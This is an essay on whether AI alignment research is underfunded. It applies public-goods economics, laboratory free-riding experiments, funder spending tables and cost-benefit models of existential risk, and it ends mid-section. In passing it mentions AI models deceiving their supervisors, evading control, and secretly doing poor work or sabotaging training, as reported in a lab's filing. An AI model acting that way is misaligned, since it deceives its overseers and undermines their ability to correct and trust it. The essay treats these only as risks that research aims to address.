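# Is alignment research underfunded? The theory of public goods applied to who pays for it

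## Why voluntary payers supply too little of a public good

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. One researcher might look for ways to train a model not to deceive the people supervising it, while another might build tests that catch deception when the training fails. Four kinds of payer fund this work. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, employ alignment researchers. Philanthropists give grants, governments run institutes and grant programmes, and universities contribute salaries and staff time. Some funds combine money from several kinds of payer. The Alignment Project, which opened in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that leads it. The institute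 lists Anthropic and Microsoft as backers, alongside Canadian and Australian government bodies and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

People disagree about whether all these payers together spend enough. Calling the work underfunded requires a standard for "enough", and the economic theory of public goods provides one. The theory also predicts that payers who each decide alone will spend less than that standard, even when they all want the research done.

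### Which outputs of alignment research are public goods

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Only one person can eat a given grain of rice, while any number can enjoy the same symphony. A good is excludable if someone can keep non-payers from using it. A landowner can fence a field, but a man who pays for a streetlight cannot stop his neighbours from walking home by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the first test to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods that everyone can consume without subtracting from anyone else's consumption, and the second to Richard Musgrave, who added it in 1959.

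Economists now use "public good" only for things that are neither rivalrous nor excludable, such as national defence, regardless of who produces them. Rivalrous and excludable things, such as food and clothes, are private goods. A film in a cinema is a club good, because the owner can turn people away but one viewer takes almost nothing from another. Fish stocks are rivalrous but not excludable, because every catch leaves fewer fish and boats are hard to keep out.

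Alignment research involves both public and private goods. Suppose a university group publishes a method for training models to report their own mistakes. A company on another continent can use it without leaving less for the group, and once the paper is out, the group cannot stop others from using it. The method is a public good, as scientific ideas generally are unless they are patented. But using it takes computing power and skilled staff. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) classes computing power, specialised talent and research funding as both rivalrous and excludable. A group that lacks these resources can read the paper but gains little else from it.

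Suppose a frontier lab builds a tool to monitor its own models and never publishes it. The tool is not rivalrous, because all the lab's competitors could use copies without making it less useful to the lab. But secrecy makes it excludable, so it is a club good with one member. Its effects can still be public. If the tool prevents an accident that would have hurt bystanders, they benefit without paying, and the lab cannot withhold that benefit. A purchase that gives the buyer a private benefit and everyone else a shared one is an impure public good, and much of what companies spend on alignment probably fits that description.

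A trained researcher is a private good in this vocabulary, because an hour worked at one lab is unavailable to any university, and an employment contract lets the lab exclude other employers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an engineering degree the same way, though it notes that a well-educated population benefits everybody. If a philanthropist pays to train fifty researchers, the highest bidder can hire them away, but the papers they publish stay available to all.

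An evaluation of one company's model, such as a set of tests for deceptive behaviour, is harder to classify. The findings are excludable if the company keeps them private and a public good if it publishes them, though mainly for people who use that model, regulate it or compete with it. The evaluators' working time is rivalrous in either case. Test questions can also become less informative with use, because developers may train later models on public ones, deliberately or by accident.

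The boundaries between these classes are not sharp, and technology can move a good from one to another, as when digital broadcasting made it possible to exclude radio listeners who had not paid. The economist James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the definition of a pure public good highly restrictive and extended the analysis to goods that are only partly collective. The prediction of undersupply requires only a benefit to others for which the payer cannot charge, even if the good is not purely public.

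### Samuelson's condition

In the encyclopedia's example of such a benefit, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, and if they split the cost, each gains 25. But if Sally pays for the station alone, Bob gets the full 100 for nothing, and if Bob pays alone, he loses 50. Whatever Sally does, Bob is better off keeping his money. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built. Economists call it free-riding when people contribute less because others' contributions will benefit them anyway.

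A radio station either exists or does not. Research comes in amounts, and the harder question is how much of it there should be. Samuelson's condition of 1954 gives the answer. *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017), a set of lecture notes, derives it for two people. The derivation makes the first person as well off as possible subject to two limits: the second person must reach some fixed level of well-being, and the economy cannot use more resources than it has. Solving that problem gives

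MRS₁ + MRS₂ = MRT.

The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of private consumption that a person would give up for one more unit of the public good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is the amount that the economy has to give up to produce that unit. An extra unit of a private good goes to only one person, whose own valuation has to cover the cost. When two people share each unit of a public good, their valuations add up. If one would give up 70 cents for another unit and the other 50 cents, a unit that costs a dollar is worth producing even though neither of them would buy it alone.

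Applied to spending, the condition says that the socially optimal total is the one at which the last dollar spent yields one dollar of benefit summed over everyone. Bergstrom (1993) adds in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that this rule is exact only if the taxes that pay for the good do not distort people's behavior.

### Five parties and one total

Suppose that five parties, alike in every respect, care about the same research. Each starts with wealth w and makes a gift g. Each also enjoys a benefit that depends on total spending G, the sum of the five gifts. A party ends up with

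w − g + 2√G,

which one can read in millions of dollars. The square root builds in diminishing returns. The first million brings each party a benefit of 2, while the step from 24 million to 25 million brings each about 0.2.

Each of the five parties decides how much to give, taking the others' gifts as fixed. Another dollar costs a party a dollar and raises its own benefit by 1/√G, the derivative of 2√G. A party therefore gains by giving more as long as 1/√G is greater than 1, so the total rises until G = 1. This is the voluntary equilibrium, the total supplied when each party gives what is best for itself given the others' gifts. If the five share the cost equally, each gives 0.2 and has a net gain of 2√1 − 0.2 = 1.8.

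Funding is optimal when an extra dollar brings the five parties a combined benefit of one dollar, which is Samuelson's condition. An extra dollar is worth 1/√G to each party, or 5/√G altogether, so √G = 5 and G = 25. Each party then gives 5, receives a benefit of 2√25 = 10, and has a net gain of 5.

| | Total spending | Each party's gift | Each party's benefit | Each party's net gain | Net gain of all five |
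|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary equilibrium | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Four parties give 5, one gives nothing | 20 | 5 (the one: 0) | 8.94 | 3.94 (the one: 8.94) | 24.72 |
| Social optimum | 25 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The middle row shows why the five cannot just agree on 25 and trust each other. A party that quietly withdraws its gift raises its own net gain from 5 to 8.94 and lowers each of the others' by only 1.06. Every party has this incentive, even one that prefers the optimum to the equilibrium.

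The five parties together spend only 4% of the optimal amount. The shortfall in welfare is proportionally smaller, because the first dollars do the most good, and the voluntary equilibrium already captures 9 of the possible 25 in net gain. A single party with nobody to free-ride on would also spend 1, so adding four more parties doesn't change the total. But the optimum grows as the square of the number of parties, from 4 for two parties to 100 for ten.

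Parties contribute too little because each pays a full dollar for research that is worth a dollar only when all five parties' benefits are added together. If each party were instead charged 20 cents for every dollar of total spending, each would independently want the total at which 1/√G = 0.2, which is 25. Economists call such charges Lindahl taxes, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. To set them, the tax collector must know what the research is worth to each party, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a party that expects to pay according to its valuation has a reason to understate it.

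Bergstrom's proviso about taxes changes the optimum, but voluntary payers still supply too little. If raising a dollar through taxes cost the economy $1.25 (an invented figure), the condition would become 5/√G = 1.25 and the optimum would fall from 25 to 16, which is still sixteen times the voluntary total.

This arithmetic does not estimate actual spending on alignment. The gap would change with a different benefit curve, parties with unequal stakes, donors who enjoy giving, or a problem that one excellent team could solve for everybody. The example also assumes that more money buys more safety. But the reason for the shortfall, that each payer weighs the whole cost of a gift against only its own share of the benefit, carries over to other cases.

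### What people do in laboratory games

Real people may not calculate like this, and economists have run laboratory experiments since the 1970s to find out. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey written for *The Handbook of Experimental Economics*, describes a simple version. Four students receive $5 each. Without talking, each chooses how much to put in an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar given returns 50 cents to the giver, so a player who cares only about money should give nothing. If everybody gives everything, each goes home with $10. In practice, groups tend to give between $8 and $12 of the possible $20, which is 40% to 60% of the optimum.

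Giving then falls as the game goes on. In a 1984 experiment that Ledyard praises for its careful design, Isaac, Walker and Thomas had groups of four or ten students play ten periods. For each token given, the group account paid every player either 30% or 75% of what the giver would have earned by keeping it. Average contributions started at 51% of the tokens and ended at 37%. Most of the fall came from the low-return groups, where contributions dropped from 43% to 17%, compared with 60% to 57% in the high-return groups. Students who had played before gave less than newcomers.

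Contributions fell more steeply in two other experiments in the survey, from 50% to 9% and from 68% to 8%. In both, the return to the giver shrank as total contributions rose, as it does in the five-party example. A party's own return on the last dollar at the optimum in that example is 20 cents, lower than in the low-return groups of 1984. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that contributions in the example would also fall steeply.

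For predicting free-riding among alignment funders, the return that each keeps from its own spending looks more useful to examine than the number of funders. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the number of players from the return to each, and found that larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew. Size alone did not have this effect in their comparison of groups of four and ten. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 participants. At a return of 30%, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the groups of four and ten, and at 75% size made no visible difference. Most of the students in these later experiments played for course credit rather than cash, over rounds lasting several days, and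 the software recorded a missed deadline as a gift of zero. Some of the apparent free-riding was therefore just missed deadlines, which made up 35% to 45% of the decisions in the later rounds for groups of 100.

It is less clear why giving declines. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* attributes it to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people will give if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. When enough players aim slightly below the average, the average falls, and the whole group can end up free-riding even though most of its members are not selfish. Another possibility is that some of the early giving is a mistake. Palfrey and Prisbrey, in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, noted that individual players swing between extreme generosity and extreme selfishness, which is hard to explain by a steady preference for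 helping. Both explanations are compatible with the finding that experienced players give less.

The decline can be avoided. In a 1977 experiment with groups of eight, relevant discussion beforehand raised the contribution rate from 31% to 71%. Punishment has a more striking effect. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four, gave each 20 tokens a period for ten periods, and set the return at 0.4 tokens for every token given. In one version, the players could only contribute. In another, they saw what each group member had given and could then pay to fine one another. Each punishment point took 10% off the target's earnings that period, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

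The option to buy such points raised gifts a great deal, though it should have changed nothing if players were selfish, since selfish players would never buy them and everybody should know it. When the same four people stayed together, the average gift in the final period was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it, and 82.5% of the players who could punish gave everything they had. When the groups were reshuffled every period, so that a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the target again, the final averages were 1.9 and 12.3. Players were fined more heavily the further their gifts fell below the others' average.

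These results may not hold outside the laboratory. Ledyard wrote of the whole field that "Nothing is known for sure", and the stakes were small, with Fehr and Gächter's students earning about $34 on average. The students' early generosity is a better guide to individual donors than to firms, because managers, unlike the students, have to answer to a company's owners. Players could also fine a free-rider only because they could see what each person gave. Alignment funding may not meet that condition, since a lab that keeps its safety spending private gives outsiders little to react to. This evidence suggests that voluntary funders will give more than self-interest would predict, at least for a while, but still less than the optimum.

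### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen researchers from institutions including the University of Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, apply this theory to AI safety as a whole, a wider field than alignment research that covers measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. They argue that AI safety can count as a global public good, comparable to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Many people can use safety knowledge without depleting it, it is hard to confine for long, and protection against a large accident benefits people in other countries too. A company pays for its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little, and states have the same incentive to leave the expense to each other. The argument is conceptual and relies on analogies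 with climate and health rather than spending data, so it gives a reason to expect a shortfall but doesn't measure one.

They also caution that calling safety a shared good could spread responsibility so thinly that the leading developers and states, which have most of the power to prevent harm, escape their particular share. They add that poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements drawn up elsewhere will slow their development, having had a similar concern in negotiations over carbon emissions.

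Another difficulty is that some safety work is hard to separate from work that makes AI systems more powerful. Incident-response plans, access controls and tools for detecting harmful content are easy to separate, but Blomquist and colleagues class technical alignment research as tightly coupled with capability. They say the same of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check unaided. A government that shares such tightly coupled research with everyone also gives it to its rivals, so it may decide not to share. Developers can also describe capability work as safety work and take the credit, a practice known as safety-washing.

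The last limit bears most directly on who pays. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in safety research than they do now if they come to expect that they must pay to develop every safety advance and then share it. The laboratory games give that worry some support, since lowering the giver's return was one of the few changes that reliably reduced giving.

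## The case that alignment research is underfunded

Judging whether the world spends too little on alignment research requires a rough idea of how much it spends now and how much would be worth spending. Public grant records show philanthropic spending fairly well, but AI companies do not publish their alignment budgets. The amount worth spending depends on how much another dollar would reduce the danger, which nobody has measured.

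### What funders spend

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Public grants from its two most relevant funds add up to about $400 million for 2025, so even one funder's total depends on what counts as AI safety.

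Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. It directed more than $50 million in 2025, according to its appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, though some of that went to other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its programme head, Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Smaller sums come from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn's money; and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

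| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1,000M | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | $50M–$60M | about $350M | AI and other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | over $130M | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | AI safety, AI welfare, some other causes |
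| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $20M–$40M | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | about $20M | Academic research on AI safety |
| Smaller funds together | under $20M | about $40M | Mostly small and urgent grants |

The totals are about $500 million for 2025 and $1.7 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is much less certain. Longview's published running total, for instance, grew by $177 million in the first half of that year, and its full-year figure was estimated by doubling that amount. Funding could also rise quickly. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create some of the world's largest charities.

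Some of this money appears twice. Coefficient gives to smaller funds that make their own grants. It also directs other donors' money, and *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that more than $200 million of what it directed in 2025, across all its causes, came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If such a donor also reports the gift, a simple sum counts it twice. Adding recipients' income to funders' grants causes more double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's main supporters, and all three are already in the table.

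Commitments can also exceed a year's spending because some grants cover several years. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the industry. Together these grants add about $138 million to the year's commitments but only about $58 million to a year's spending. Money can also stay in a fund after it is raised. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million.

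Alignment research is only part of each of these totals. Epoch's work on AI trends, for example, helps people understand the industry but does not make models do what their users intend. Zaremba does not say how the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million is divided; an equal split among its four areas would give model safety about $33 million. Among the grants that Coefficient describes, the clearest case is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Adding $70 million for Redwood and $10 million for an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety gives $240 million from one funder, so philanthropic commitments to alignment are at least that large.

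Governments contribute less than philanthropists do. The first round of the UK-led Alignment Project comes to about $36 million, and OpenAI's gift to the project was $7.5 million, according to Business Today (2026). That gift could be counted as corporate, philanthropic or government funding, because the money came from a company, a charity called Renaissance Philanthropy administers it, and a government institute runs the programme. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. The UK government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and Canada opened its own institute with C$50 million over five years. Those budgets pay for testing and policy advice as well as research. A reasonable guess for all governments combined is $100 million to $200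 million a year, of which a minority goes to alignment research.

The largest gap in the figures is what the frontier labs spend on their own safety staff and computing. Their joint giving is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* records a little over $5 million for 11 projects. But their internal budgets could be as large as all the philanthropy. If five labs each had 200 people working on safety and spent $1 million a year per person on pay and computing (both numbers are invented), the total would be $1 billion a year. Headcounts don't resolve the uncertainty, because outsiders disagree about whom to count. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected that its count included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

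Allowing for overlaps, philanthropists and governments probably committed about $1.6 billion to AI safety in 2026, give or take a few hundred million. Perhaps $500 million of that was for alignment research, though the published figures are consistent with anything from about $275 million to more than $1 billion. These amounts exclude the labs' own spending.

### How much would be worth spending

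The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the best-known answer in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large. But Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, so he turns to the price that governments put on safety.

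US agencies value a life saved at about $10 million when they decide, for example, whether a road barrier is worth its cost. At that price, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to escape a 1% chance of death. Average GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so removing a 1% risk of everyone dying would justify giving up more than a year's output. Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5% of GDP annually. This calculation includes only people now alive and assumes the money removes the whole risk.

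Jones's model drops that second assumption. One person stands for the whole population, with an income y. This person spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of some years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy a future worth V, which β discounts to the present. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV,

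where u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. The best x satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV.

The left side is the value of the last dollar if consumed, and the right side is its value if spent on protection, which is the drop in risk it buys times the value of the future. If the right side were larger, the person would spend more. This is a form of Samuelson's condition, because everyone pays at once and everyone is protected.

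Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)·c turns the condition into a formula for s, the share of income to spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones calculates v by dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180. He sets δ at 1% and η at 0.01, which he regards as low. Since 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP. Jones treats this as a rough guide, because both η and δ change as spending changes.

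A fuller answer depends on how quickly money reduces risk. In Jones's baseline case, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of that reducible part, a second year's GDP removes half of what remains of it, and so on. The danger arrives after ten years. Under these assumptions, according to Jones's conference slides of August 2025, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The calculated optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

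| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the reachable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The starting risk varied between 0% and 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove between 0% and 100%, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in the remaining 1.8%. Jones's later chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is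 justified in most cases.

### Checking the model in plain dollars

The baseline result looks wrong by the model's own figures. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of that risk, a benefit worth only 30% of a year's GDP. Yet the calculated optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, a total of about 158% of one year's GDP, to remove two thirds of the risk, a benefit worth about 40%.

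The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. The equations in the March 2025 version measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income. Giving up a share of ten years' income costs ten times as much as giving up the same share of one year's, so the equations understate the cost of mitigation by a factor of ten.

With both sides in the same units, even the first dollar of mitigation returns about 42 cents in the baseline case, so the best amount to spend is zero. Because the equation multiplies the risk by the value of life, every ten-year figure in the table still holds if the risk is ten times as high: 15.8% corresponds to a risk of 10%, and 8.3% to a risk of 5%. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The back-of-envelope estimate of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year over a decade, or about $54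 billion a year. The simulations use the same equation, so their average would also fall, and more runs would give zero as the best amount to spend.

This weakens the claim that a cautious estimate of 1% is enough to justify enormous spending, but a higher estimate could still justify it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At those levels, the corrected calculation still gives spending of 8% to 16% of GDP a year. But the argument now depends on survey answers about an unprecedented event, and a sceptic can reject those answers without rejecting the economics.

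The result is equally sensitive to the assumption about how much safety money buys. Jones used a round number that was not based on evidence about safety research. It is rather pessimistic, since it implies that spending a year of American output, about $30 trillion, would buy a quarter of a percentage point of safety. If the first few billion dollars of well-chosen research would do far more than that, a small budget could be an excellent investment even where a huge one is not.

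### The claim of a thousandfold gap

Others have used Jones's percentages to measure underfunding. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, compared them with global AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) A New York Times column, reprinted in DT Next as *Future-proofing*, made the same comparison and put current spending at 0.03% of what Jones could justify. The $100 million figure came from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who had analysed grant databases.

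Even for 2024 that number was too low. Coefficient's own commitments that year came to $168 million. A year later Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work, $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, as to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. Measured against the post's figure of $290 billion for 1% of American GDP, the gap shrinks from about 3,000 times to between 400 and 650 times. At the $1.6 billion of 2026 it is about 180 times, before one counts a dollar of what the labs spend. (The upper end of the post's range contains a slip as well. If 1% of GDP is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion, not the $1.5 trillion given.)

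The comparison would fail even with a better estimate of spending, because its two sides measure different things. Jones's recommended spending covers everything that might reduce the risk, including economic output deliberately given up, as in the pandemic. Grant databases record research projects, training courses and policy groups. If governments slowed AI development at a loss of 1% of GDP, they would meet Jones's recommendation even if alignment researchers received nothing. In the slides, Jones leaves open which measures would work, but mentions slowing down, investing in safety research, concentrating on narrow systems such as medical AI, and taxing AI chips to pay for safety work. Jones also describes a smaller sum, $100 billion a year, as easy to justify.

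The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that research is an available way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. He argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that nobody will do that because AI is too valuable. This goes too far, because a lab that finds a better way to detect deception in its models has reduced some of the risk without slowing down. But Gans is right that a willingness to pay for safety does not show that it can be bought, and Jones's figures don't show how much of it researchers can supply.

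### What another billion dollars would have to achieve

Current spending is so far below any of these optimal totals that we can set them aside and ask whether the next billion dollars would be worth spending. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A billion dollars of alignment research would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.3 in a million.

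That is a low bar, but the spending in Jones's baseline would not meet it. There, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, so even the first and most useful billion dollars lowers it by only about 0.1 in a million. At the break-even point, the research is worth only about $3 to each American, so nobody would pay for it alone out of self-interest.

Other ways of valuing lives set a higher bar.

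| Standard | Cut in risk that would justify $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Americans only, at $10 million a life | 0.3 in a million |
| Americans only, at $750,000 a life | 4 in a million |
| The whole world, against charities that save a life for $5,000 | 25 in a million |

The middle figure comes from the economist Judith Chevalier, who, Gans reports, calculated the value of life implied by what society spends on protection from asteroids. In Jones's uncorrected equations, that value would already reduce the optimum to zero in the baseline case. But asteroid defence is also a public good. If governments spend too little on it, for the reasons Samuelson gave, the value of life inferred from their budgets will be too low, and using it to judge spending on another public good repeats the mistake.

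The third standard matters most to philanthropists. In a reply to Impatient_Longtermist's post, a commenter pointed out that some health charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, while Jones's calculation values a life at $10 million, some 2,000 times as much. A billion dollars would save 200,000 people if these charities could spend it all at that rate. To save as many people on average, the same amount spent on alignment research would have to lower the risk to the world's eight billion people by 25 in a million. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who compare safety measures with one another using a standard price of life and do not choose between AI and malaria. Both have a point, because the same research can be underfunded by a transport ministry's standard and well funded by the standard of a donor with better options.

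Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including those from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Counting the value of future generations would make the extra spending easier to justify, but their argument does not depend on it. Their conclusion is about catastrophes in general, and it does not settle how much of the extra money should go to alignment researchers.

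There is little direct evidence of what the next billion in funding would achieve. Coefficient wrote in 2025 that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants it was making with its main funder's money. Some of those opportunities existed because that funder had declined them, and others because grantees wanted more varied backers. This suggests that good projects were going unfunded, but Coefficient was looking for donors, and a ratio between two grants doesn't show how much good either would do. Since then, Coefficient's annual commitments have roughly tripled, and it now says staff time is the main limit on its impact.

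### What is known about research in general

Economists concluded that markets supply too little research long before alignment research began. Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, observed that a firm paying for basic science cannot predict what it will find, and that most of the discoveries will be useful to somebody else. A company with many product lines has a better chance of using the discoveries, but even a large one captures only part of their value. Profit alone will therefore draw fewer resources into basic research than society would want.

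Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, added that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they have no need to pay. Research is also risky, and investors cannot fully insure against failure, so they avoid projects that would be worthwhile for society. Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in the most basic research.

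The size of the shortfall remained uncertain for decades, partly because a company's research both gives other companies ideas to build on and takes customers from them. The first effect makes research more valuable to society than to the company that pays for it, and the second does the reverse. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects in data on American firms from the 1980s and 1990s. They used patents to see which firms worked on similar technology, and sales to see which competed for the same customers. Changes in tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others, helped them distinguish causation from correlation.

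The gain from shared ideas was much larger. An extra dollar of research earned society a return of about 55% a year, compared with about 21% for the firm that spent it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and found a wider gap, with a social return of nearly 60% and a private return of about 15%.

The direction of this result probably carries over to alignment. Frontier labs build similar models by similar methods, so what one lab learns about training or inspecting a model is likely to be useful to the rest. In the 2013 study's terms, the labs are close neighbours in technology, and such firms produce large spillovers. Much alignment work is also basic in Nelson's sense, since a researcher who studies how a network represents falsehoods cannot say in advance which product, if any, will benefit. The labs also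 compete closely for customers, but a safety method is no less useful to the public because it helps one lab win business from another.

The 60% estimate does not carry over to alignment research, because Bloom and his co-authors measured productivity, sales and stock market value, which do not capture the benefit of preventing an accident. If alignment research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, its social return could be far above 60%. If it fails, or if labs use it mainly to sell more capable systems, the return could be far lower. The firms in these studies were also spending their shareholders' money to make a profit, whereas Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give money away to benefit other people. A funder who already counts the benefit to strangers has less of the bias that Nelson and Arrow described, so the evidence on spillovers applies best to the labs' own budgets,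 the part of total funding that outsiders cannot see.

Even for the labs, these studies support a much smaller claim than the one built on Jones's percentages. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen concluded that the best level of research spending for society was at least twice what firms were spending. The case for a gap of a hundred times or more also depends on the scale of the possible disaster and on the belief that research can make it less likely.

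## The case that AI companies will pay for it themselves

The firms in the spillover studies spent heavily on research that also helped other companies, because they kept enough of the return to make it worthwhile. Frontier labs may fund alignment research for the same reason. A model that ignores instructions sells badly, and a developer whose model causes an accident loses customers, harms its reputation and has to pay damages. If those losses are large enough, labs will fund alignment research out of self-interest, and philanthropists and governments will need to pay only for the research that labs don't fund.

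The history of chatbots supports this view. Early large language models continued a piece of text and often failed to do what the user asked. In 2022 OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that its alignment researchers had helped to develop. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, and its competitors followed. Donors paid for some of the early research, which dates from OpenAI's years as a charity. Once the method helped companies sell products, they no longer needed donors to keep using it.

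The labs also depend on their own models. In the October 2026 filing for its planned share listing, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. The company warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A lab whose model secretly did poor work would be among the first harmed, so it has a private reason to look for misbehaviour that no customer would notice.

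### A private return in the five-party example

Alignment research that also improves a lab's products is an impure public good, because it produces a private benefit as well as a shared one. The economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed such goods in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984). A party can free-ride on others' spending for the shared benefit, but it has to spend its own money to get the private one.

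The five-party example can show how much difference this makes. Suppose that each party also earns a private return on its own gift, so that it ends up with

w − g + 2√G + 2r√(5g).

Only the last term, the private benefit, is new. It depends on the party's own gift g and is scaled by r. If all five parties give equally, 5g equals the total G, so the private benefit is r times the party's benefit from the shared total.

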